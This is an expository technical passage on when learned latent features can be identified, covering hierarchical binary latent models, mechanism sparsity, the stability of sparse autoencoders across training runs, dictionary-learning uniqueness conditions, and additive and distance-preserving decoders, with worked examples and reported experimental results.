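Even suitable data can lack anchors if one latent variable affects every output. If reading ability influences the answer to every question in a mathematics test, no question depends on geometry alone. Questionnaire designers can try to write questions that each measure one thing, but people analysing existing texts or genes have to hope that anchors exist.

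### Layers of binary latent variables

Many latent variables are binary, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. A rotation would not keep them binary, but other changes would. Instead of "knows algebra" and "knows geometry", a model could use "knows algebra" and "knows exactly one of the two". The new pair contains the same information, since together the two features determine whether the student knows geometry. But a geometry question depends on only one of the original features and on both of the new ones, so the pattern of connections can again rule out the new pair.

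Gu and Dunson (2021), in *Bayesian Pyramids*, stacked such variables in layers. The bottom layer holds the observed variables, which must be categorical, such as DNA letters or survey answers. Above it are layers of binary latent variables, with a single categorical variable at the top. Each variable depends only on variables in the layer directly above it, and a connection matrix of 0s and 1s shows which ones.

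Gu and Dunson require every binary latent variable to have at least three pure children, which are variables in the layer below that depend on it alone. Two are not enough. With one skill and two yes-or-no questions, there are five unknowns: the share of students who have the skill, and each question's success rate with and without it. But the answers provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible answer pairs must add up to 1. With three questions, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. For larger models, the proof uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem, which gives conditions for a three-way table of probabilities to have only one decomposition, whereas a two-way table usually has many.

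Identification then proceeds layer by layer. The observed data determine how the bottom layer depends on the first latent layer and how often each combination of first-layer values occurs. The same theorem can then be applied to these frequencies to identify the next layer, and so on to the top. The result is unique up to reordering the variables within each layer. Because each variable needs three pure children, each layer can have at most a third as many variables as the one below. A test with 27 questions can therefore have up to nine variables in the first latent layer and three in the second.

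The guarantee covers the connections and probabilities in the population but not each student's skills. A student may guess the right answers to all three geometry questions, and even someone who knew the model perfectly could not tell that the student had guessed.

### Deep discrete encoders

Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, extended the approach to counts, continuous measurements and other kinds of data. In their model, the probability that the binary variable Aₖ equals 1 is

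1 / (1 + exp(−bₖ)), with bₖ = βₖ₀ + Σ βₖₗAₗ,

where the sum runs over the variables Aₗ in the layer above. The coefficient βₖₗ is zero if the two variables are not connected. The observed variables depend on the first latent layer through a similar sum, which sets the average of a Poisson distribution for word counts, for example.

Lee and Gu require only two pure children for each latent variable, as long as the remaining children can distinguish any two combinations of latent values. They also prove a version without pure children, which divides the lower layer into three groups. In each of the first two groups, every latent variable must be paired with a different child, and in the third, every latent variable must have at least one child. This version allows a variable such as reading ability to affect every question, but its guarantee is only generic, meaning it may fail for a set of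 coefficients that has probability zero.

A likelihood with several layers of binary variables has many local maxima, so the choice of starting values matters. Lee and Gu obtain them in stages:

1. A singular value decomposition, which approximates a table by a few underlying patterns, removes noise from the data. The algorithm then reverses the nonlinear function that links the latent variables to the data.
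2. A second decomposition reduces the result to as many dimensions as there are first-layer variables.
3. A rotation method called Varimax looks for the orientation with the sparsest connections.
4. The estimated values of the first layer serve as data for the second, and the procedure repeats.

The second phase improves these estimates by alternating between latent variables and coefficients. The algorithm draws a random value for each latent variable in turn, given the current values of the others. This avoids computing the probability of every combination of latent values, which would be impossible for larger models, since 30 variables in one layer and 10 in the next have about a trillion combinations. The algorithm then updates the coefficients with a penalty that sets small ones to zero, and the remaining coefficients give the connection matrices. Lee and Gu prove that the penalised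 estimate converges to the truth as the data grow, but the proof applies to the best possible solution, which the algorithm may not find.

They tested the method on simulated data with 486 observed variables and five latent layers. The table shows the share of correct entries in each connection matrix.

| Connections between | 500 examples | 4,000 examples | 16,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and layer 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
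| Layers 1 and 2 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 61% | 67% | 74% |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 60% | 62% | 64% |

Tossing a coin for every entry would score 50 per cent on average, so the estimates for the deepest layer were not much better than chance. Errors accumulate because each layer is a noisy version of the one above. In practice, only the first two or three layers of a five-layer model are reliable enough to interpret, although the theory covers all five.

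### Reading the connection matrices

In a recovered connection matrix, the column for a latent variable lists every observed variable it directly affects, which helps a reader name it. The row for an observed variable lists the latent variables that explain it. A zero means that changing the latent variable cannot directly affect that observed variable. In educational testing, experts often write such a matrix by hand to record which skills each question requires, so a matrix learned from students' answers could be used to check theirs.

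Lee and Gu fitted a model with eight variables in the first latent layer and two in the second to 5,883 newsgroup posts. They named the first-layer variables using their most characteristic words and the posts' newsgroup labels, which the model had not seen. They named the two second-layer variables "recreation" and "technology". Topics such as "cars" and "software" were connected to both, which a tree of topics could not represent because each topic in a tree has only one parent.

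The model also predicted held-out words better than two other topic models with equally many latent variables. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, was 398, against 499 and 512. A much larger version of one of those models reached 232, but its topics shared many words and were less coherent. Limiting the model to a few distinct topics therefore made its predictions considerably less accurate.

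Naming the recovered variables still takes judgement. Lee and Gu analysed the answers and response times for 29 questions from an international mathematics test, and found seven skills below a single top-level variable. The average estimated value of that variable was 0.62 among students who strongly agreed that mathematics was one of their favourite subjects and 0.29 among those who strongly disagreed. Lee and Gu interpret it as interest in mathematics. But the averages for the algebra skill were almost the same, 0.62 and 0.32, so general mathematical ability would explain the numbers just as well. Identifiability could show that the variable is not an accident of training, but it would not show which name is right.

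Lee and Gu also applied their method to pixels, using images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3. A decision tree based on seven binary latent variables recognised 92.6 per cent of new digits, compared with 92.0 per cent for a variational autoencoder. One variable indicated a zero-like shape, and others indicated different rotations. These digits have roughly the same size and position, so each pixel has a more stable meaning than in ordinary photographs. For DNA sequences, Gu and Dunson report that a classifier using the features of their two-layer model was about as accurate as a specially tuned convolutional network, a standard neural network for images and sequences.

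### Sparse effects over time

Sparsity can also apply to how latent variables influence one another, which lets the approach work on images and video. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) consider latent variables that change over time and may respond to actions. Every pixel may depend on every latent variable, but each latent variable must depend on only a few latent variables at the previous step and only a few actions.

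Suppose a video shows a rectangle, and one button makes it wider while another makes it taller. Each button changes only one of the features w (width) and h (height), but it changes both of the rotated features p and q. For example, widening the rectangle by one unit raises p by 0.6 and q by 0.8. The rotated features therefore need four connections to the buttons instead of two.

The theorem compares a learned graph of such connections with the true one. Under its other assumptions, a model that fits the data must include all the true connections, up to reordering, and may include extra ones. If the learned graph has no more connections than the true graph, the two must be the same. Since the true number is unknown, training penalises connections to keep the graph sparse.

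The true graph must also meet a condition that separates the latent variables. This condition holds automatically if each latent variable depends only on its own past, as with the independent sources in ICA, but it can also hold when the variables influence one another. For example, one action might change width and height, a second height and grey level, and a third grey level and width. No action affects only one variable, but the first and third have only width in common, the first and second only height, and the second and third only grey level. If every action changed both width and height, the actions could not separate the two. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the theory to interventions and to partial disentanglement, in which some latent variables remain mixed.

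Sparse effects are plausible when an experimenter can make narrow changes. In the Perturb-Seq technique that Moran and Aragam describe, biologists alter one targeted gene at a time and measure the response of individual cells. Sparse effects are less plausible for a drug that affects many processes at once. Long gaps between observations can also make a system with few direct effects appear to have many. If height influences width after one second and width influences grey level a second later, a camera that records only every two seconds will make height appear to influence grey level directly.

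## Recovering features by letting only a few be active at once

Sparsity can also limit how many features are active in any one example. A photograph may show an elephant and a ball, but not most of the thousands of other things a network can recognise. If few features are active at a time, a representation can hold more features than it has dimensions, and under some conditions the features can still be told apart.

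### More features than dimensions

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, say that a representation is in superposition if it is a linear function of the latent variables and some of the variables' directions are not at right angles to each other. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles, so a network that represents more features than that in it has to let some of their directions overlap.

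Linearity means that the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. Klindt and colleagues tested this on an image network with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both. The sum of the first two representations was close to the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's representation but not in the raw pixels. Addition alone can't fully explain how a network represents a scene, though, because the sum for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle is blue or red.

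Dictionary learning tries to undo superposition. It approximates each representation x as

x ≈ Dz,

where the columns of the dictionary D are atoms of length 1 and the code z has at most k non-zero entries. Both D and the codes have to be learned from the data. Classical algorithms alternate between them, solving an optimisation problem for every example. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with an encoder that computes the code directly, usually with one matrix multiplication followed by a function that sets most entries to zero. This makes it fast enough for billions of tokens.

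### When a code is unique

Even with a known dictionary, a point can have more than one sparse code. Take the atoms

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

The point (2, 1) has two different two-atom codes:

(2, 1) = 2a₁ + a₂ = a₁ + √2 a₃.

If the atoms stand for width, height and overall size, the first code describes a rectangle by its width and height, and the second by its width and size. Negative coefficients allow a third code, 2√2 a₃ − a₂. A penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients would favor the second code, whose sum of 1 + √2 is less than the first code's 3, even if the data came from a₁ and a₂.

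The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. It is 3 here, since any two atoms are independent but a₁ + a₂ − √2 a₃ = 0. If two different k-atom codes gave the same point, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. Codes with k atoms are therefore unique whenever 2k is smaller than the spark. In this dictionary, the condition guarantees uniqueness only for one-atom codes.

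Finding the spark of a large dictionary takes far too long. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, is easier to compute. Codes are unique if k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2. For the three atoms, μ is 0.71 and the limit is 1.2, which again allows only one active atom. However, the test is very conservative. For codes with 40 active atoms, it requires a coherence below 0.013, but any dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.03. The test therefore can never show that such codes are unique in an SAE of that size.

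The restricted isometry property considers groups of atoms and also covers noisy data. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. In words, decoding a sparse code must roughly preserve its length. If this holds with δ below 1 for all z with up to 2k non-zero entries, two different k-atom codes can't produce the same point, and codes that are far apart produce points that are far apart. Any two of the three example atoms satisfy it with δ = 0.71. All three together do not, because the vector (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 and decodes to zero.

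Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that k log(K/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, for a suitable dictionary of K atoms with k active. For 40 active atoms out of 4,096, this expression is about 185. Checking whether a particular dictionary is suitable is hard, since 4,096 atoms have more than 10⁹⁶ subsets of size 40.

When the dictionary also has to be learned, the codes must be varied enough. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, the data would determine only their combined direction.

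### An argument from classification to readable features

Klindt and colleagues combine these results with linear identifiability in a three-step argument. First, a trained classifier represents the latent variables up to a linear map, as in the theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. Second, if the latent variables are sparse, sparse coding can undo the linear map and recover them up to order and scale. Third, because nobody knows the true latent variables of real data, researchers have to use tests of human understanding to judge whether the recovery worked. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the same three steps.

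For the third step, they use tasks such as word intrusion, in which a person tries to find the word that doesn't belong in a list chosen to illustrate a feature. In a 2012 experiment they cite, people's precision on an interpretability task was 46 per cent for ordinary word vectors and 92 per cent for sparse, non-negative ones. In a 2015 experiment with other word vectors, accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent.

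The steps don't yet fit together into a proof. The theorem used in the first step assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are latent variables, but under superposition it has fewer. The theorem also places the latent variables on a sphere, where typically all of them are non-zero, while the second step needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches.

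The third step assumes that true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them. That is plausible for a mixture of elephants and balls, but not for the sum of a rectangle's width and height. The tests also depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", if the topic is fruit, the intruder is "android", but if the topic is operating systems, it is "orange". Better scores therefore show that sparse codes are more readable, but they are weak evidence that the codes match the latent variables.

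### Different runs, different dictionaries

If the argument worked in practice, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose reported that they don't in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). This instability is now a commonly cited failure of SAEs, for instance in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

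Song and colleagues argued in a position paper the same year that interpretability research should prioritize consistency. They compared dictionaries from two runs by matching their atoms and measuring the cosine similarity of each matched pair, and they considered the TopK SAE stable by this measure. This common design keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero.

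In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call consistency a "bare minimum" requirement, because two runs that propose different mechanisms for the same network cannot both be correct. That reason is too strong, since two different sets of features can both correctly describe one process, as voltage and current do for a resistor. But a researcher who has seen only one dictionary can't tell which of its features depend on the seed.

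Under their definition, an SAE is identifiable if two runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same code for every input, up to reordering the atoms and reversing their signs. Two runs can learn the same dictionary but give different codes. In the three-atom example, two encoders could share the dictionary and still represent (2, 1) with different atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

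The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a space of only k dimensions. It shows that comparing dictionaries isn't enough, but not that the dictionaries of real SAEs have this defect.

### A condition that can be measured

To guarantee stable codes, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property to what they call the approximate restricted isometry property. They require the original property only for the union of the atoms active for one input and those active for another, rather than for all combinations of atoms. In the three-atom example, the relaxed property holds if the data use only one atom at a time, and fails if some inputs use a₁ and a₂ while others use a₁ and a₃.

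The violation can be measured for a set S of atoms. Let G be the table of dot products between the atoms in S. If the atoms are at right angles, all eigenvalues of G are 1. The measure is the average squared deviation from that,

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. For two atoms whose cosine is c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so R is c². For a₁ and a₃ it is 0.5.

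The main theorem considers two SAEs that satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε. It adds two assumptions about the codes:

- For every atom, some two inputs have that atom in common and no other. For every two atoms, some two inputs use one each and have no atoms in common.
- Whenever a set of k atoms is active, its coefficients vary in all k dimensions.

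Under these assumptions, the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs match up to order and sign, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does. The proof treats each set of active atoms as a flat patch that approximates part of the data. Low reconstruction error forces every patch of the first SAE to lie close to a patch of the second. Two patches that share only one atom meet in a line along that atom, and the matching patches of the second SAE must meet in nearly the same line, which pairs the atoms of the two SAEs. The isometry condition then makes the codes agree.

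After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. They replaced the assumption and repaired the proof. Lean has checked the main argument, but not the step that derives the argument's diversity condition from the new assumption.

The theorem establishes statistical but not structural identifiability, and only for the distribution of data that the SAEs were trained on. For k = 40, the formula in the proof also requires an error of at most about 1 per cent of an input's length, even if the atoms within each union are exactly at right angles.

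### Three changes to the design

Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to identifiability in standard SAEs and change the design to address each.

A standard SAE allows only positive coefficients, so it often learns two opposite atoms, d and −d, for a property that can vary in two opposite directions. Their absolute cosine is 1, the worst possible coherence. The new design keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, so one atom can represent both directions.

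The training loss includes an **isometry penalty**, which estimates R(S). Checking all pairs of inputs would take too much computation, so the penalty uses the 2k atoms with the largest entries before the encoder sets any entries to zero. These atoms are the most likely to interfere with one another.

**A multistep encoder.** One matrix multiplication is a crude way to find a sparse code, because overlapping atoms all respond to the same part of the input. The new encoder starts from a code of zeros and repeats the step

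z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times. Here S and W are learned matrices, b is a constant vector, and AbsTopK keeps the k largest entries in absolute value. The term Sz lets the current code correct the next one. With the three example atoms, k = 2 and suitable matrices, the first step reconstructs (2, 1) as (1.75, 0.75) and the second as (2.00, 0.88).

The team trained several copies of each design with different seeds and matched their atoms. They measured the overlap between two copies by dividing the number of atoms active in both by the number active in either, so the overlap is 1 if the copies always use the same atoms. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The real data were activations from the twelfth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For Pythia, each SAE also had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time.

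| Design | Synthetic: overlap | Synthetic: squared error | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: cosine of matched atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| Signed features | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| Signed features and penalty | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| All three changes | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

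On the synthetic data, the full design was almost perfectly stable. The standard SAE was at a disadvantage there because the true coefficients were negative as often as positive, and an SAE with only positive coefficients needs 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 signed features. The isometry penalty made no difference, probably because random atoms in so many dimensions are already nearly at right angles to each other.

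Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the learned dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds one atom at a time to fit what the previous atoms left unexplained. For the signed design, this raised the overlap on synthetic data from 0.487 to 0.914. The dictionaries were therefore largely stable, and the one-step encoder had kept the overlap low.

On Pythia, signed features alone worked best. Of the 40 active atoms, two standard SAEs shared about 23, two signed SAEs about 31, and two with the full design about 22. The penalty made the codes from the slower algorithm more consistent, but those from the SAE's own encoder less consistent. On activations from the image network DINOv2, the version with the penalty was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.585, and the full design was the least stable, with 0.356.

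The full design has the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia but also the lowest stability. A lack of expressive power in the encoder can't explain this, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation takes runs with different starting points to different solutions, and that a more flexible encoder may have more such solutions. They also mention that 4,096 atoms may be too few to represent the activations. In that case, many dictionaries could do about equally well while leaving out different parts of the data, and a better optimiser would not make them agree.

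The theorem doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because its conditions don't hold. A squared error of 0.15 corresponds to an error of almost 40 per cent of an input's length, but the proof allows only 1 per cent. Even the synthetic run with a squared error of 0.001 has a typical error of about 3 per cent. That run was still stable, so the theorem's bound is stricter than necessary.

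Greater stability brought little practical benefit in these tests. When the team used the Pythia features to detect known concepts, all four designs had an accuracy of about 0.91.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

The reconstruction loss may be part of the problem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that a representation is a sparse sum of true feature directions, and ask which SAEs minimise the loss. If an SAE has more atoms than there are true features, many solutions perfectly reconstruct features that occur one at a time, including some solutions in which no atom points along a true feature.

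Training can also stop at a bad solution. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two atoms with one active at a time. Suppose the first atom's encoder responds equally to both features and its decoder always returns (½, ½), while the second atom never activates. The total squared error is 1, whereas an SAE with one atom for each feature would have an error of 0. Yet small changes to only the encoder or only the decoder don't reduce the error, and the inactive atom receives no training signal. Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum and prove that one exists for a large class of activation patterns that merge features. A partial minimum is weaker than an ordinary local minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together might still reduce the error.

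They use the same theory to explain feature absorption, in which an atom for a general concept fails to respond to some instances of it. For example, one atom may respond to most dogs, while a separate atom responds to border collies instead. Someone who reads the first atom as "dog" will miss the collies. Absorption can occur whenever a concept has subconcepts.

Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties some atoms to directions known in advance. On synthetic data with 1,000 true features, it raised the share of unanchored features recovered by a TopK SAE from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent. The true features of image embeddings from the network CLIP are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each labelled class instead and anchored 30 atoms. The share of class averages matched by an atom rose from 0 to 24 per cent. This shows that labels can steer a dictionary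 towards the labelled classes, but not that the classes are CLIP's own features.

The analysis relies on an approximation that holds only if each of the n features is active on at most one in n inputs, so that typically no more than one feature is active at a time. But in the synthetic data, about ten features are active at once. The results are therefore a guide to what can go wrong in an SAE, but not to how often it does.

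### Atoms that persist across sizes

Differences between runs don't rule out a common set of underlying features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from one dictionary of M atoms, and that the dictionary satisfies a version of the restricted isometry property. They prove that if the codes are varied enough, no other such dictionary can represent everything exactly with fewer atoms per input, and any that does so with fewer atoms in total needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

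They illustrate this drawback with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the two together. To describe a tree on its own, the person would need this word and a second one meaning "without the pavement". The words "tree" and "pavement" would have been enough for every case.

Real SAEs have fewer atoms than there are features and reconstruct imperfectly. For them, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle". Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all but the m most common features. If training gets close enough to the best possible loss, an SAE with m atoms approximately recovers every feature for which

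pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. Larger SAEs have a smaller T(m), so they recover the common features and add rarer ones. Two SAEs can therefore differ in their rare features and agree on the common ones.

The team tested this on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the atoms in a 4,096-atom SAE had a match in every larger one. When the training texts differed, 26 to 59 per cent of the atoms matched. For principal components, the directions of greatest variation, the match rate was usually near 0 and never above 15 per cent.

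A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a match. The atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 would meet it, although they led to different codes for (2, 1). In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never come that close by chance, so the matches are evidence of shared structure. But they don't show that the atoms are the same, or that the SAEs use them on the same inputs. The agreement also doesn't prove that the atoms exist as the theory describes them, since all the SAEs had the same architecture and objective.

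Peng and colleagues also show why related concepts limit what sparsity can determine. Suppose that a₁ is the direction for "dog" and a₂ the direction for "collie", with activations z₁ and z₂. Since every collie is a dog, z₁ is positive whenever z₂ is. For any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

Both sides use the same number of atoms and activate them on the same inputs, but the direction for "collie" differs. So the data can determine when each feature is active without determining its direction. This matters to anyone who wants to use the direction to change a model's behaviour.

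The theory also predicts that a general feature lost as an SAE grows will return when the SAE grows further. This happened for some features, such as the one for words beginning with "a". But the temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs more active atoms, so setting k too low may have caused it.

### Identifying something other than atoms

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, respond to the instability of SAEs by looking for a quantity that the model does determine. They treat a language model's layers as steps in time and look for a list of functions of the activations whose values at each layer are a matrix A times their values at the previous layer, apart from inputs from other tokens. Mixing the functions with an invertible matrix T changes A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues don't depend on how the functions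 are mixed. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the error in estimating the eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples. They observed this rate on one of three language models, Qwen3-8B-Base.

Eigenvalues describe how quickly patterns grow or fade across layers, but not what the patterns mean. Their associated directions predicted the effects of interventions on a grammatical task better than random directions, but worse than principal components. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". Eigenvalues also cannot yet reliably identify a type of model, because a test based on them classed two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as distinct.

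### Making a dictionary part of the model

An SAE is normally a post hoc tool because the original network runs without it. Engineers can make it part of the network by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. This usually makes the network less accurate because the reconstruction is imperfect. Engineers can then freeze the dictionary and fine-tune the network's other weights until it works well with the reconstructions.

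The later layers of the resulting model receive only what the active atoms contain. Changing a coefficient changes the output, so the features pass the causal test for built-in interpretability. This holds only if no connection bypasses the dictionary. The layers before the dictionary can remain as hard to interpret as they were, and so can the way later layers combine the atoms.

Freezing the dictionary also determines which features this model uses, but another dictionary might have worked equally well. An SAE trained from a different seed would produce a different fine-tuned model, and each explanation would be faithful to its own model's computation, as with the two rectangle networks. Some language models need no separate dictionary because they learn sparse features from the start of training.

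## Recovering features by limiting how the decoder may bend or mix them

A flexible decoder can undo almost any rearrangement of its features, but a restricted one can do so only if the resulting decoder still belongs to the permitted family, so a smaller family leaves fewer wrong solutions. One useful restriction makes the decoder add up separate partial pictures, and another stops it from stretching distances. Neither requires side information or sparse features.

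### Adding up partial pictures

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, divide the features into blocks and give each block its own decoder. The picture is the pixel-by-pixel sum of the results:

D(z) = D₁(z₁) + D₂(z₂) + … + Dₘ(zₘ).

In a picture of two balls, z₁ could contain the horizontal and vertical position of the first ball, and z₂ the position of the second.

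Suppose the balls move only up and down, at heights a and b, and the brightness of one pixel is a². A rival network might use the features p = 0.6a + 0.8b and q = 0.8a − 0.6b. In terms of these features, the brightness is

a² = (0.6p + 0.8q)² = 0.36p² + 0.96pq + 0.64q².

The brightness a² contains the term 0.96pq, so it can't be written as a function of p plus a function of q. An additive decoder with one feature per block therefore can't produce this brightness from p and q. If the brightness were a instead of a², it would equal 0.6p + 0.8q, which is additive. So additivity excludes such mixtures only if the decoder is nonlinear.

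The general proof uses the same idea. Let s and t be learned features in different blocks, and treat a and b as unknown functions of them. Since the learned decoder is additive, the effect of s on a pixel can't depend on t. Differentiating D₁(a) + D₂(b) with respect to s and then t must therefore give zero:

D₁″aₛaₜ + D₁′aₛₜ + D₂″bₛbₜ + D₂′bₛₜ = 0,

where the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to s and t. The derivatives of D₁ and D₂ are lists with one number per pixel. If none of the four lists is a weighted sum of the others, the equation can hold for all pixels only if every coefficient is zero. Then aₛaₜ = 0, so at any given point a depends on only one of the two learned features.

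Lachapelle and colleagues call this condition on the lists "sufficient nonlinearity". For larger blocks, it covers all first and second derivatives within each block. Two balls moving in two dimensions give ten lists, so the picture must have at least ten pixel values. The team checked numerically that a simple data set of smooth-edged balls meets the condition.

If the network also reconstructs the training pictures perfectly and two more assumptions hold, each learned block is an invertible function of one true block. Each partial decoder must give different partial pictures for different inputs, and the latent values in the training data must form one connected region. With two separate regions, the first learned block could represent one ball in the first region and the other ball in the second. The theorem assumes almost nothing else about the distribution, so the positions of the balls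 may be strongly correlated.

The guarantee only separates blocks from each other, so a ball's position can appear in any coordinate system. Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee, but fewer pictures are sums of such parts. In the pictures of a single rectangle, a pixel is black only if it lies within both the width and the height. The effect of the width therefore depends on the height, and an additive decoder would have to put both in one block. In pictures of two separate rectangles, it could put each rectangle in its own block, but it could not separate a rectangle's width from its height.

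### Combinations missing from the training data

An additive decoder can also draw combinations absent from its training data. Suppose the training pictures never show both balls in the upper half, but each ball appears there while the other is low. Each partial decoder then learns to draw its own ball at every height, so their sum is correct even when both balls are high. Only the split of the constant background between the partial decoders remains undetermined, because any split with the right total produces the same picture.

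Separated features are not enough for this. An unrestricted decoder might have one feature per ball and draw every training picture correctly, but nothing would determine what it draws when both balls are high.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested both claims on small colour pictures of two balls, with ten random initialisations per design. In the first data set, the balls moved only vertically, and the training pictures never showed both in the upper half. The score there is a version of the MCC that compares ranks. In the other two, the balls moved both vertically and horizontally, and the score is the R² of a regression tree that predicts a ball's position from the matching block. All scores are percentages.

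| Test | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights, combinations seen in training | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights, both balls high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Positions, independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Positions, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the kinds of pictures they were trained on with very small errors, so the difference in the scores comes from the features. The additive decoder could also generate pictures with both balls high, which the ordinary decoder could not. The additive decoder's score fell when the team trained it on disconnected regions, as the theory predicts.

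The ordinary decoder's score also rose, by 24 points, when positions were dependent, so the higher scores for dependent positions do not necessarily mean better separation. Joshi and colleagues warn that standard scores depend on hidden assumptions about how the data are generated. The difference between the two decoders' scores on the same data is better evidence of separation than either score alone.

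### When objects hide one another

Additivity requires that moving one ball change a pixel by the same amount wherever the other ball is. This fails when one ball covers the other, because moving the hidden ball does not change the covered pixels. Lachapelle and colleagues removed pictures with overlapping balls from the data sets in which the balls move in both directions. An additive decoder could still combine two overlapping positions, but it would add the colours of the balls instead of drawing one in front of the other.

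Object-centric networks, which learn a separate group of features for each object, often avoid this problem with masks. Each object's decoder outputs a partial picture and a score for every pixel, and a softmax across objects turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 at each pixel. An object in front can then fully determine a pixel's color. But each weight depends on all the objects, so the decoder is no longer additive and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also excludes scenes with two identical objects, because swapping them gives the same picture. It therefore only partly explains why object-centric networks separate objects without labels.

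An earlier method encourages additivity without separate decoders by penalising every second derivative of the decoder that involves two different features. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that these derivatives are all zero exactly when the decoder is additive.

### Preserving distances

The second restriction limits how much the decoder may stretch or shrink distances between nearby points. A decoder D is locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if

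‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖D(z) − D(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖

for all points z and z′ that are close enough together. If L is 0, the decoder preserves local distances exactly and is called a local isometry. Suppose that equal steps in the height h always change the picture by the same amount. Equal steps in h³ then do not, so a distance-preserving decoder can't use h³ as a feature. It can use mixtures such as p and q, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

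In the paper that distinguishes statistical from structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues turn this into a theorem about retrained networks. Suppose that all networks with the lowest possible loss compute the same outputs, and that their decoders are smooth, invertible and locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz. If the feature vectors also fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), any two of these networks have the same features up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

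ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between two feature vectors, and c depends only on the number of features.

The proof maps one network's features to the shared output and then back to the other network's features. The combined map changes local distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If L is 0, the map preserves distances exactly, and the only such maps are rotations, reflections and shifts. A result from geometry limits how far a map that nearly preserves distances can be from one that preserves them exactly.

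The condition is strict. For three features, c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. If the decoder changes local distances by 1 per cent, the bound is already 2.7 times Δ, which excludes nothing. The condition is also hard to check in a large network. Nelson and colleagues argue that common techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, push networks towards meeting the condition, but they don't claim that these techniques bring L close to 0.0014.

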